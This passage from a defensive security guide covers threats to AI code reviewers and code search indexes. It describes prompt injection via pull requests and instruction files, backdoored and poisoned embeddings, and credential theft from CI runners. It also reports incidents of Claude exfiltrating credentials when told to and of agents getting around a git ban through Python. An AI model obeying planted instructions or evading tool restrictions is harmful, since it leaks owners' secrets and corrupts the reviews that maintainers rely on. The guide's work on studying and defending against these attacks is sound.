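False alarms cause more trouble in practice when a verdict can block a change than when it is only advice. If the check failed on any security finding, a reviewer that flagged as readily as Opus 4.5 did in the framing experiment would block most correct changes, and maintainers would soon override it out of habit. They could have it fail only on severe findings, but the model also rates severity, so a persuasive description could affect that rating too.

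A failed result should also stand until a maintainer has looked at it, because a later run may otherwise replace it by chance. When Alexopoulos and colleagues repeated the reviews of the plainly described changes that the two products had rejected, 18 of 290 repeat reviews ended in acceptance.

Many repositories require at least one approval before anyone can merge a change. On 1 September 2026, GitHub began letting Copilot's reviewer supply one. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. That assessment alone doesn't count towards merging, but if an administrator turns approvals on, Copilot can also submit an approval that counts towards the required number.

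Copilot's approval feature launched as a public preview and is off by default. A company can keep it off everywhere or let its organisations decide. Each organisation can then set it for all its repositories, enable it for some, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators. Those administrators can also limit which file paths Copilot may approve. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, just as they cancel a person's, so a contributor can't get approval for one version of the code and merge another.

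These conditions limit where Copilot can approve, but they don't make its judgement more reliable. Suppose the bank requires one approval on its internal repositories so that a second employee sees every change. If Copilot's approval counts, an employee, or a thief who has taken over the employee's account, can write a change, get Copilot's approval and merge the change without a second person looking at it. The author may also be able to influence Copilot's review, since Copilot reads instruction files from the branch under review.

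The rule may also allow a change that no person wrote or approved. In late August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The approval announcement sets no separate condition for these changes, so an administrator who wants a person to approve them should test the default before relying on it.

The library is somewhat better protected because only a maintainer can merge an outside contributor's changes. That protection would disappear if the maintainers set approved changes to merge automatically. Alexopoulos and colleagues warn that this could endanger many other projects if they depend on the library. They suggest removing AI security reviews from automatic pipelines for untrusted contributors altogether, since a favourable result may create false confidence. This seems too strict where the verdict is only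 advice, given how many bugs recent models find, but it is reasonable where the verdict counts towards merging.

Practitioners expect fully automatic review to be faster but disagree about whether it makes code better or worse, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). People also learn how a project works by reviewing changes to it, and the study describes a cycle in which shallow reviews leave them less able to review later changes. For a library with three maintainers, losing that knowledge could matter as much as an occasional missed bug.

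*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the contributor revises a change until the model has no more suggestions, and a named person then decides whether other people should also review it, depending on how critical or complex it is. This works among colleagues, but a hostile contributor could use the same process to find a version that the model accepts. The named person should therefore judge the risk from the files that the change touches, without relying on the model's review.

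GitHub's settings can support such a division. *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (GitHub, 2026) describes a rule that requires a set number of approvals from named teams for chosen files. The library could require a maintainer's approval for all code and let Copilot approve only documentation corrections. The maintainers would have to exclude instruction files from that permission, because AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md look like documentation. They should also confirm with a harmless pull request that Copilot's approval can't satisfy the rule meant for a maintainer.

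## Models that encode code as vectors or labels

An AI reviewer can judge the date fix better if it also sees the functions that call the changed code. Some harnesses find these functions by searching an index of the repository. The search relies on an encoder, and an author can influence which functions it retrieves for the reviewer, even though the encoder writes no text.

### From code to a vector

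An encoder first splits code into tokens, so a function name such as parse_date may become several short pieces. *CodeBERT* (2020) describes an early and widely used encoder. It puts a special marker in front of the tokens and uses the whole sequence to compute a vector for the marker and each token. The marker's vector represents the whole snippet. To label code, a small second model turns that vector into one of a fixed set of labels, such as "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable".

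Encoders accept only a limited number of tokens. In *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026), a study of code indexes, the limit was 4,096 tokens, and each entry became a vector of 1,024 numbers. If the software truncates a longer file, the part it cuts off has no effect on the vector. A classifier could then label a file harmless without processing a faulty function at the end. Splitting long files into pieces avoids this, although a piece may lack context that the encoder needs.

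Length can matter below the limit too. In *CLARC*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested searches over C and C++ functions, first with helper functions as separate entries and then with the helpers joined to the function that calls them. On a 100-point scale for ranking quality, joining the helpers lowered the score of CodeT5+, a 2023 encoder, from 44 to 21, but raised the newer Voyage-code-3's from 67 to 89. The two versions have different numbers of correct answers, so the contrast between the models is more informative than either change alone.

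### A search in numbers

A code index stores one vector for each piece of code. The search software turns the query into a vector as well, then ranks the pieces by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (|q| × |v|)

The dot product q · v is found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A cosine similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

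Suppose the query "parse a date" has the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5. The table compares this vector with those of the library's own parser and a function from one of the 40 dependencies.

| Function | Vector | q · v | Product of lengths | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The library's parser | (4, 3) | 24 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.96 |
| The dependency's function | (15, 8) | 77 | 5 × 17 = 85 | 0.91 |
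| The dependency's function after an edit | (20, 21) | 144 | 5 × 29 = 145 | 0.99 |

The library's parser ranks first until the dependency's author adds a comment and some unused code to the dependency's function. The function behaves as it did before, but its vector has moved and it now ranks first. These numbers are invented, and an edit is more likely to move a vector towards the query in two dimensions than in a real index, where most edits would move it in some unrelated direction.

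### Whose good faith matters

Three groups can influence the result: those who wrote the encoder's training data, those who wrote the indexed code, and whoever wrote the file the encoder is evaluating. The repository owner may belong to all three groups or to none.

| Who supplies the input | When trust in the owner helps | When it is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the training data | The owner trained the encoder on its own code | The encoder came ready-made, trained on strangers' code |
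| Authors of the indexed code | The index holds only code that the owner has accepted | The index also holds forks, dependencies or other owners' projects |
| Author of the file being judged | The owner wrote the file and wants an accurate label | An outside contributor wrote it, or the operator suspects malware |

Most operators download or rent their encoder, so the honesty of the library's maintainers does not make the encoder's training data any safer. Their honesty does more to protect the index, provided that the index contains only their base branch.

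The boundary also differs from that of an AI reviewer because an encoder follows no instructions and has no tools. A hostile file can only make its output wrong. However, the program that fetches and splits the files is ordinary software and could have the kind of flaw that exposed CodeRabbit's server.

The harm from a wrong output depends on how it is used. A programmer who gets an irrelevant search result can skip it. A wrong "not vulnerable" label is more serious if the project uses the label to decide which changes need human review. Search results can also go straight into a language model's prompt, which brings back the risks that the encoder doesn't have.

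### From a dependency to the reviewer's prompt

Suppose the library's hosted app indexes the source code of all 40 dependencies. One of them, a calendar package, has a function that checks whether a date exists. According to a comment above it, the function also rejects overlong input, but it does not. The indexing program sends the function and its comment to the encoder, then stores the vector next to the original text.

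Weeks later, the contributor submits the date fix, and the app turns the changed lines into a query. The calendar function is among the three closest matches, so the harness copies its text, including the false comment, into the reviewer's prompt. The model may then review the changed code as if overlong dates never reach it and leave out a warning. If the comment had contained an instruction, it could have caused a prompt injection.

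The model can't tell that the function came from the calendar package unless the index recorded its origin and the harness passes it on.

### Edits that don't change what the code does

Researchers often test code models by changing a program's text but not its behaviour. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a literature review, covers many such edits, from renaming variables to moving words within a comment. Ideally, an encoder used for search gives the original and edited versions similar vectors.

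Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 14 embedding models (encoders that output vectors) in *Lost in the Latent Space*. They had a language model rewrite 300 short C++, Java and Python programs, which gave 4,500 pairs of original and rewritten programs. Every rewritten program passed 100 tests of its behaviour. They measured the shift between the two vectors in a pair as 100 × (1 − cosine), so the edit in the example above has a shift of 5.1. Adding a moderate amount of dead code, which never affects the result, shifted the Qwen3-8B embedding model's vectors by an average of 5.3, close to the shift from that edit.

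The table gives the average shifts for the heaviest edits. The last column comes from a separate test and shows how often the ten closest matches included a solution to the same problem in another programming language.

| Model | Loops and branches | Names, layout and comments | Dead code | Same problem found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeR | 7.3 | 12.2 | 22.1 | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.7 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 99.1% |
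| Voyage-Code-3 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 8.9 | 98.5% |
| Ada-002 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 50.4% |
| Llama-Embed-8B | 11.3 | 18.5 | 30.7 | 14.2% |
| UniXcoder | 16.7 | 28.8 | 45.3 | 12.6% |

Adding dead code shifted the vectors most in 13 of the 14 models, and rewriting loops and branches shifted them least in all 14. The vectors from UniXcoder, a 2022 model, moved furthest, so results for encoders of that generation probably overstate the problem in newer ones. But a small shift doesn't guarantee good search. Ada-002's vectors moved less than CodeR's on every kind of edit, yet it found the same problem half as often. Models spread their vectors out differently, so a distance that is trivial in one may change the ranking in another.

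Small edits may matter very little. *CreativeBench* (2026) found that renaming one variable shifted the CodeXEmbed model's vector by 0.08 on the same scale, and adding a short comment shifted it by 0.75. Lengthening the comments from 184 to 801 characters shifted it by 3.3, nearly half the median distance between solutions that different language models wrote for the same task. Long comments can therefore have a noticeable effect even in this fairly stable model.

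Removing names altogether does more damage. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Voyage-code-3 ranked the right function first in 86% of searches for functions that used a project's own data types, but in only 57% after random names replaced the real ones. OpenAI's larger embedding model fell from 72% to 19%. For functions that needed only standard types and library functions, Voyage-code-3 fell only from 81% to 73%. Training two of the encoders on code with altered names did not close the gap.

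*Candidate Recall in Large-Scale Code-to-Code Retrieval* (Venuta, Tosoni and Ferragina, 2026) describes the best of its 17 models as robust to changes in style, comments and names. However, when a language model rewrote Java code and the researchers then removed the comments, the share of correct results in CodeXEmbed's top 50 fell from 87% to 72%. A single comment may barely change a vector in this model, but the comments together still help it find the right code.

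An attacker would benefit most if good documentation could push irrelevant code up the ranking. *SACL* (Gupta, Lakshmy and Xie, 2025) tested this by removing the comments and replacing the names in only the correct function. With the encoder GIST-large, that function fell from first place to 288th on average. When all the functions lost their names and comments, it fell only to 87th, so the rest of the drop came from competition with better-documented code that did something else. This is an extreme case, and removing only the comments hardly changed the ranking in that test. Still, a reviewer could miss an important function because its author chose poor names.

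A search model that is better at most tasks can still be worse at some. For example, the bank might want to find slightly altered copies of a function with a known flaw. On a benchmark of such copies, Venuta and colleagues measured a precision of 70% for a version of CodeT5 from 2021 and 29% for the larger CodeXEmbed, even though CodeXEmbed did far better on most other tests. They suggest that strong models may discard the surface details that identify a near copy.

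### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add examples to an encoder's training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden association that affects only certain inputs. *BadCS* (2023) describes a backdoor attack on code search in which altered examples pair a chosen word in the queries with a chosen feature in the code, such as a line that does nothing. The trained model behaves normally unless a query contains that word, in which case it recommends code with that feature.

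*Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023) studied such attacks on CodeBERT and CodeT5. Altered examples made up about 5% to 12% of the training data, depending on the word, which is a large share of a big public collection for an outsider to control. Both papers predate today's embedding models, so they show how the attack works but not how much data an attacker would need to alter now. Code completion models also learn from public repositories, so planted examples could plausibly influence their suggestions too.

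Maintainers can't find a backdoor in an encoder by reading their own repository. If they train the encoder further on their code, they can check the examples they add, but they don't control the original training data.

### Poisoned indexes

An attacker needs much less material to influence an index. Gadey and colleagues built one from 12,053 pieces of code in which developers had fixed known flaws, then added 85 pieces with planted vulnerabilities, 0.7% of the total. Each of the 85 matched a programming task that a user might request. For each task, a search system chose three pieces of code, and a language model used them to write an answer.

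The matching planted piece was among those three for all 85 tasks. The answer contained the planted type of vulnerability in 79 cases with Code Llama 13B, and in 68 each with Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B. When clean versions replaced the planted pieces, Code Llama still produced the same types of vulnerability in 25 cases, so the poisoning accounts for about 54 of its 79 failures. Adding security advice to the prompt as a defence reduced the failures to between 34 and 60, depending on the model.

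Retrieval was perfect partly because each request described the task that the planted piece performed. On 50 other programming tasks, a planted piece reached the model in eight cases, and six of the answers were vulnerable. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model scored the answers. It counted 68 of Qwen's 85 answers as vulnerable, while a second model counted all 85.

*ImportSnare* (2025) poisoned documentation to make models recommend particular packages, and reports success rates above 50% for some popular libraries. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) used vulnerable code that already existed in real projects, with an average success rate of 48% according to Gadey and colleagues. An index could therefore do similar harm by accident, for instance if it contains a version of a function from before a security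 fix.

All three studies measured models that write code. A reviewer reads the retrieved code but doesn't need to copy it, so these rates don't apply to reviews. The finding that a few well-matched entries can reach the prompt applies more broadly, because it depends on the search and not on what the model does afterwards.

### What to index, and for whom

The safest default for the library is to index only the base branch. If the index also includes open pull requests, one contributor's text can turn up in the review of another contributor's change, perhaps long after the maintainers have rejected the pull request it came from. Indexing forks is worse, because anyone can create one, and they fill the results with near copies that may include unfixed flaws. To search the contributor's new code during a review, the app can build a temporary index of the changed files and delete it afterwards.

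This takes little time for a small project. At the speeds that Venuta and colleagues measured on one workstation, a small Qwen3 model would encode ten megabytes of code in a little over two minutes, and the larger version of CodeXEmbed would take about 24 minutes.

Indexes on developers' machines need the same attention. According to Cursor's *Index your Codebase*, the code editor by default indexes every file except those the user excludes, and it updates the index as the code changes. A maintainer who checks out the date fix on a laptop to test it may therefore add the contributor's files to the index before anyone has accepted them.

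Sharing an index saves time but creates another trust boundary. Cursor's *secure codebase indexing* explains that copies of a codebase are 92% similar on average across users in an organisation, so a new user can start from a teammate's index. The Decoder's *Cursor slashes codebase indexing from four hours to 21 seconds* reports the time saved on a large codebase. *Securely indexing large codebases*, snowan's unofficial notes on the design, describes cryptographic proofs that prevent a user from receiving data about files they don't already have. If the proofs work as described, they protect private files and keep text the user doesn't already have out of the results. They don't protect against a malicious dependency that both teammates have installed.

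A vendor that serves several customers should keep their indexes separate, or at least exclude, before each search begins, everything the customer may not read. The vectors need as much protection as the code because they retain a good deal of information about it. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on vectors from OpenAI's larger embedding model to identify which of 50 programmers had written a piece of code, and it scored about 0.98 out of 1. The bank should treat vectors of its private code as confidential even if the vendor deletes the files.

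Each entry should also record the repository, file, commit and package version it came from, because cosine similarity does not reflect origin. The harness can then exclude dependencies from a search, or tell the reviewer that a function came from the calendar package. If a release of that package turns out to be malicious, the operator can delete its entries and look for reviews that used them. Deleting entries would not remove a backdoor in the encoder, so the operator would have to replace the model and recompute every vector.

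## Choosing controls and testing them

A misleading passage can reach the library's review job through a search index, a description or an instruction file, and the maintainers can't predict how the model will respond to it. Most of the controls available to them therefore act on the job around the model. It makes sense to start with controls that have no drawbacks and to leave until last those that deprive contributors of a service or take up maintainers' time.

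### What each control stopped in live tests

Isbarov and colleagues tested seven sets of controls against the nine GitInject attacks that arrive by pull request. Four of these attacks are meant to change the verdict, four to steal a credential, and one to run up model charges. The team also tested each set of controls on five legitimate review tasks, such as finding a real flaw or noticing that the documentation no longer matched the code. They ran every attack and task five times.

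| Controls | Honest tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | What still got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
| No credentials stored at checkout | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | All four verdict attacks, theft of the Gemini key, the cost attack |
| Restricted tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | All four verdict attacks, the cost attack |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Both attacks through the description, the cost attack |
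| Author filter | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this set |
| Advisory-only permissions | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
| Checkout, tool and Markdown controls together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | The verdict attack through the description, the cost attack |
| The same three plus the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this set |

The table counts attacks that the team chose, so "2 of 9" doesn't mean that a real attack has a 22% chance of success. Restricting tools and removing Markdown files each made one honest task fail, and only one failed when both were applied, so they probably interfere with the same task.

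### Keep credentials out of the checkout

GitHub's standard step for copying code onto the runner also saves the job's token there, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. This lets later commands contact GitHub without logging in again, but an agent that can read the saved settings can also read the token. Adding `persist-credentials: false` to the workflow file stops the step from saving it.

This line blocked three of the nine attacks without making any honest task fail. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the step, with or without an AI agent. However, none of their five honest tasks involved pushing code, and a job that pushes code would need another way to log in.

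The setting doesn't protect credentials from other sources, so the attack on the Gemini key still worked.

### Remove tools and permissions

Removing the agent's shell access stopped all four thefts, including the theft of the Gemini key, but it also prevented the agent from completing the one legitimate task that needed a shell. This result applies only to the methods used in these attacks. Microsoft had reached a model key through a file-reading tool, so the maintainers should also limit which files the remaining tools can open.

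Teams that run an AI code reviewer should remove its shell completely if the review doesn't need it, because a list of forbidden commands is easy to get around. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) mentions reports of agents that were barred from using git and got the same result through a Python script.

Advisory-only permissions stop the agent from merging a change by itself, but all nine attacks still succeeded under them. A verdict attack succeeds once the review omits the flaw, before anyone decides whether to merge. The maintainer then makes that decision using a corrupted review that looks like any other. The credential thefts also succeeded, because an agent that can't merge can still post a stolen token in a comment.

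The library should still use advisory-only permissions because they prevent a misled agent from putting code directly on the base branch, a benefit the test did not measure. But the maintainers need to read the code as carefully as they would without the AI review.

### Load settings and instruction files from the base branch

Removing every Markdown file from the checkout blocked all six attacks that used instruction files. It also hid legitimate documentation changes from the reviewer and would remove the maintainers' own guidance.

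Loading these files from the base branch should block the same six attacks without either of those drawbacks. Isbarov and colleagues did not test this version, so the library's maintainers should test it themselves.

Skipping the AI review when a pull request changes only instruction files wouldn't help, because the contributor can add a small code change to the same pull request.

### Isolate execution

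An isolated job runs in a container or virtual machine, much like the sandboxes CodeRabbit used in its fix. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains why the company puts most of its security effort into isolation. Isolation limits the damage and also reduces the number of decisions people have to make. Permission prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that blocks network access by default and allows changes only inside the project folder.

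One of Anthropic's internal exercises shows why a more resistant model isn't enough. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste a ready-made task into Claude Code. The task included ordinary setup steps and an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, which Claude followed in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, defences meant to detect a stranger's instructions had nothing to detect. Blocking the network connection or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the leak. The same would apply to the library if a harmful instruction got into the maintainers' own file on the base branch.

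Isolation can still fail if the permitted connections allow too much. A filter limited Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside report showed that a file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's Anthropic key. Claude used that key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account, and the filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. The filter now accepts only the credential issued for the current session.

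The library's job must contact its model provider and GitHub, and strangers can have accounts on both. So the maintainers should restrict both the addresses the job can contact and the credentials it can use at each one.

The model key needs extra care because the harness uses it for every call. Terok, the open-source environment that Vyskočil and colleagues built, keeps keys outside the agent's container, where a separate program adds the real key to each outgoing request. Terok also gives the agent its own copy of the repository, and a person decides which commits to forward to the real one. The paper describes the design but reports no attack tests.

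Anthropic reports that well-established isolation software held up in all its products, while the parts it had written itself failed. This is a vendor's account of its own products, though fairly candid about the failures. It suggests that the maintainers should use GitHub's fresh runners and a widely used container system, and write as little of their own isolation code as possible. Isolation also makes monitoring harder. Customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and the logs Anthropic offers instead don't provide live monitoring.

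### Separate the job that reads from the job that writes

A code review tool has to read text written by strangers, but the job that reads it doesn't need permission to post comments. That job can run the model with a read-only token and pass its findings to a second job, which has permission to comment and runs no model.

Splitting the work into a reading job and a writing job only helps if the writing job treats the reading job's findings as untrusted. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow from OpenAI's Codex repository that is split this way. The reading job asks Codex to suggest labels for a new issue from its title and text, and the writing job applies them. A stranger who can influence Codex's answer can therefore influence which labels the writing job applies. A wrong label usually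 does little harm, but it would be serious in a project that records permissions in labels, as Nakibly and Babo recommend, because those labels are only reliable if no agent can set them.

The library's writing job should accept findings only in a fixed form, such as a file name, a line number and a short comment. An ordinary program can check that the file and line exist and reject text that looks like a credential, but it can't check whether the comment is true.

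### Permissions held outside the conversation

When an agent divides work among several helper agents, the harness can give each helper different permissions. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev built one such harness, CapScope, for agents that repair bugs (*Authority Is Not a String*, 2026).

1. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call receives the user's request and a list of the project's file names. It proposes the permissions the task will need, such as which folders to read, which files to change and which commands to run.
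2. An ordinary program checks this proposal and fixes it as the maximum for the whole task. The harness stores the permissions outside the text the model works from, so nothing the model reads later can add to them.
3. When the main agent delegates a step, the helper receives only part of that maximum. The helper that runs the tests can't change the code, while the one that writes the repair can.
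4. The harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it, and refuses the call if they don't cover it.

Under CapScope, if a test prints an instruction to change a signing key in the code, the helper running the tests might request the change, but the harness will refuse it. CapScope does this without trying to recognise hostile text.

Bouras and colleagues planted instructions in five places, including the README, AGENTS.md and test output, in five small Python projects. They compared CapScope with three other arrangements, running each 75 times.

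| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Bug repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference because the planted instructions asked for ordinary-looking work, such as editing a project file. The shared policy was weaker than CapScope because the repair required permission to change code, and the policy applied that permission to every agent.

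Under CapScope, the model still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness let it through in only three. In all three, the attack came through AGENTS.md, and either the harness had granted too broad a permission or the planted text had influenced how the main agent described a helper's task.

CapScope took about twice as long as running without limits, partly because the model often repeated a refused request. Two of its seven failed repairs happened because the initial permissions left out a change the task needed. The evidence comes from one small model and short tasks. CapScope also doesn't stop a permitted test command from executing whatever code the project contains, or an agent from misusing any permission it holds.

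The library could apply the idea more simply. Every review needs the same few permissions, so the maintainers can list them once instead of asking a model to predict them. A fixed list also avoids a weakness that Bouras and colleagues did not test, which is that a contributor can choose the names of the files in a pull request.

### Limit who can start a run

An author filter starts the job only for people on a trusted list. It blocked all nine attacks in GitInject because every attack came from an outsider. It would not have stopped an attack from a stolen maintainer account or through an instruction file that the maintainers had already merged.

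The filter blocked only one of the five legitimate tasks in the test, but it would be much more disruptive for the library. Its maintainers set up the job to review outside contributions, and the filter would refuse all of them. The filter suits a company whose employees write nearly all the code.

Owners who want to limit who can start an AI workflow may have to write the filter themselves. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 ready-made workflow components from GitHub's AI category and related searches, and found that only 21 let the owner control who could start them. About 30% of the components did not use a language model, but even among the rest, the share offering this control was under 3%.

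The library can accept a limit on spending more easily than a limit on people. A program can reject very long descriptions before the job calls the model, and the maintainers can allow one automatic review per pull request. These limits would also reject some large but honest contributions. The potential financial loss is modest. Isbarov and colleagues estimate that 100 hostile pull requests would cost the owner between $32 and $111 in model fees.

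### Require human approval

GitHub can hold a workflow run from an outside contributor until a maintainer approves it. If the maintainer refuses, the agent never starts and no attack can succeed, but an approved agent runs with the same weaknesses as before. Isbarov and colleagues therefore treat approval as a different service and list no success rate for it in their table.

Approval adds security only if the person can tell a dangerous request from a safe one and takes the time to do so. Anthropic says that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. A better measure would be how often people approve harmful requests, which Anthropic doesn't report.

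Other evidence suggests that many people stop reading the prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness alone may not help. The respondents were volunteers who reported their own habits.

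In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) linked user review to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little to judge the action.

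What an approval prompt shows matters as well as how many prompts there are. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line. A command that runs a project's build script looks the same whether the script deletes temporary files or the source code. People also can't stop an action that no prompt mentions. In tests reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker who split a payment into small pieces always succeeded when the policy set no limit on the total, because each piece was too small to need approval.

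A program could check the effects of a command instead. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Caper that first runs each command in a sandbox without network access. Caper records which files the command changed, which credentials it read and which connections it tried to make. A separate model then decides whether those effects fit the user's request. If they don't, Caper undoes the command.

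With Caper, harm occurred in 6.7% of one set of tasks, compared with 19.7% without any approval and at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems. In a second set, each dangerous task had a harmless twin that used the same command. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins, while the same model without the record of effects blocked 61.8%. The record therefore improved the model's decisions rather than just making them stricter. Neither set included an attacker who knew about Caper, and such an attacker could write code that is harmless in a sandbox but does harm later.

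The library's maintainers would approve at most one run per pull request, so they would face far fewer prompts than a developer who approves each command. They could reduce the number further by requiring approval only when a change touches instruction files, workflow files or build settings. Before relying on GitHub's approval setting, they should test it with `pull_request_target`, the trigger their job uses. They should keep human approval for every merge and release.

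### Check the workflow files automatically

A workflow file is ordinary text, so a conventional program can check it for some mistakes before the job runs. sisaku-security's rule reports any outsider-controlled field that the workflow file places directly in the prompt of a known AI component. The rule checks only four prompt settings. It would have caught the mistake that sisaku-security attributes to Cline, but it can't detect text that the model fetches during the run. Separate rules cover who can start the job and which tools it has.

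Wang and colleagues built a more thorough checker, TaintAWI, which follows outsiders' text into a prompt and the model's answer into later steps. It reported 519 possible flaws in 13,392 workflow files. The researchers confirmed 496 as exploitable under their definition, and 343 were new. They gave priority to reporting 187 of the new flaws and had received 26 replies, and in 24 of those cases the maintainers accepted or fixed the problem.

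TaintAWI's reports were correct 95.6% of the time, which makes them worth a maintainer's time, but this figure doesn't show how many flaws it missed. The study also excludes shared caches and ordinary command injection, so a clean report wouldn't rule out the cache attack that Cline described or the flaw in Roo Code's workflow. These checkers are useful whenever someone edits a workflow file, but they can't replace a test of the running job.

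### Test the whole job

The maintainers should test a copy of the repository with the same workflow, permissions and model, but with fake secrets. They can then extend the harmless test for instruction files to every other kind of input in the inventory, again from an account without write access. They can also test the limits directly, for instance by checking whether the job can contact an address it should not reach.

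Each attack test needs a matching run without the attack. The maintainers can blame a misleading description for a missed planted flaw only if the reviewer finds the same flaw without that description. They also need legitimate tasks like those in GitInject, because a job that refuses every pull request would pass all the attack tests.

Agents outside a test may read the text used in it. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff shared the working prompt in an internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The team added a unique marker so it would notice if an agent picked the text up. The library's maintainers should delete their tests when they finish, or a later agent may find them in an old issue.

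### Why simulations missed real attacks

Simulated tests are cheaper because they don't run real jobs. The simulator gives the model a description of its tools and makes up the result of each call. Isbarov and colleagues checked three such simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, against live GitHub runs of the same 69 attack cases. In the live runs, 14 attacks succeeded and 55 failed.

| Simulator | Real successes it predicted | Real successes it called safe | Live failures it called successful | Overall agreement |
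|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 10 (71.4%) | 8 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live results more often than AgentDojo did, but they detected none of the successful attacks. A program that called everything safe would get the same score, because 55 of the 69 attacks failed.

The simulators missed the real attacks because they didn't reproduce the runner. On a real runner, the model could follow an instruction to look for the saved token and find it. The simulation had no saved token to find, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. The simulators also recorded attacks as successful that failed in practice, because GitHub's environment or the agent's sandbox blocked an action that the simulator allowed.

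The three simulators were not designed for this setting, and a simulator that included the runner's files and restrictions would do better. A simulation can still help a team compare how models respond to many texts, but the maintainers can't use it to determine whether a stolen token could leave their own job.

### How many clean runs are enough

By Isbarov and colleagues' calculation, an attack that fails in all five runs could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. This is the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of rates that fit a small number of trials. When no run succeeds, the upper end is

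upper bound = z² / (n + z²)

where n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which makes z² about 3.84. For five runs, this gives 3.84 / 8.84, or 43%. By the same method, an attack that succeeds in all five runs could have a true rate as low as 57%.

| Runs with no success | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
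| 380 | 1.0% |

The maintainers would therefore need about 380 clean runs to lower the upper bound to 1%. One successful attack among those runs would raise it to about 1.5%. Anthropic's hosted service costs $15 to $25 per review on average, so 380 runs would cost $5,700 to $9,500. The result would apply only to one attack text with one version of the model and harness.

Controls outside the model are much easier to test. A tester can confirm that the harness has no shell tool by checking its list of tools. A few runs and a look at the log will usually show whether the harness loads instruction files only from the base branch. This is a good reason to put the firmest limits in the harness and the workflow file.

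A low success rate can also give false comfort when attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker has a 9.5% chance after 100 attempts and a 63% chance after 1,000.

Anthropic reports similar figures for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark: roughly 0.1% for single attempts, and 5% to 6% after 100 attempts in which the attacker adapts. The second figure is lower than the 9.5% the formula gives. Rounding could explain the difference, because a true rate of 0.06% would give about 5.8%. Another possible explanation is that attempts on the same task tend to fail together and so aren't independent.

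Someone would almost certainly notice if one contributor made 1,000 attempts on a small library, but an attacker could instead send one pull request to each of 1,000 projects that use the same reviewer. If the model fails 0.1% of the time, each project is well protected against a single attempt, but the attacker still has a good chance of succeeding somewhere.

### The completed threat model for the library

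The three maintainers own the repository and operate the review job, and they share any loss with the library's users. Their most valuable asset is the ability to publish a release, followed by the accepted code, the reliability of their reviews and the money that can be spent through the model key. They let the reviewer take instructions from text on the base branch, but it may use everything else it reads, including dependencies and earlier comments, only as information.

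They divide the work among four jobs.

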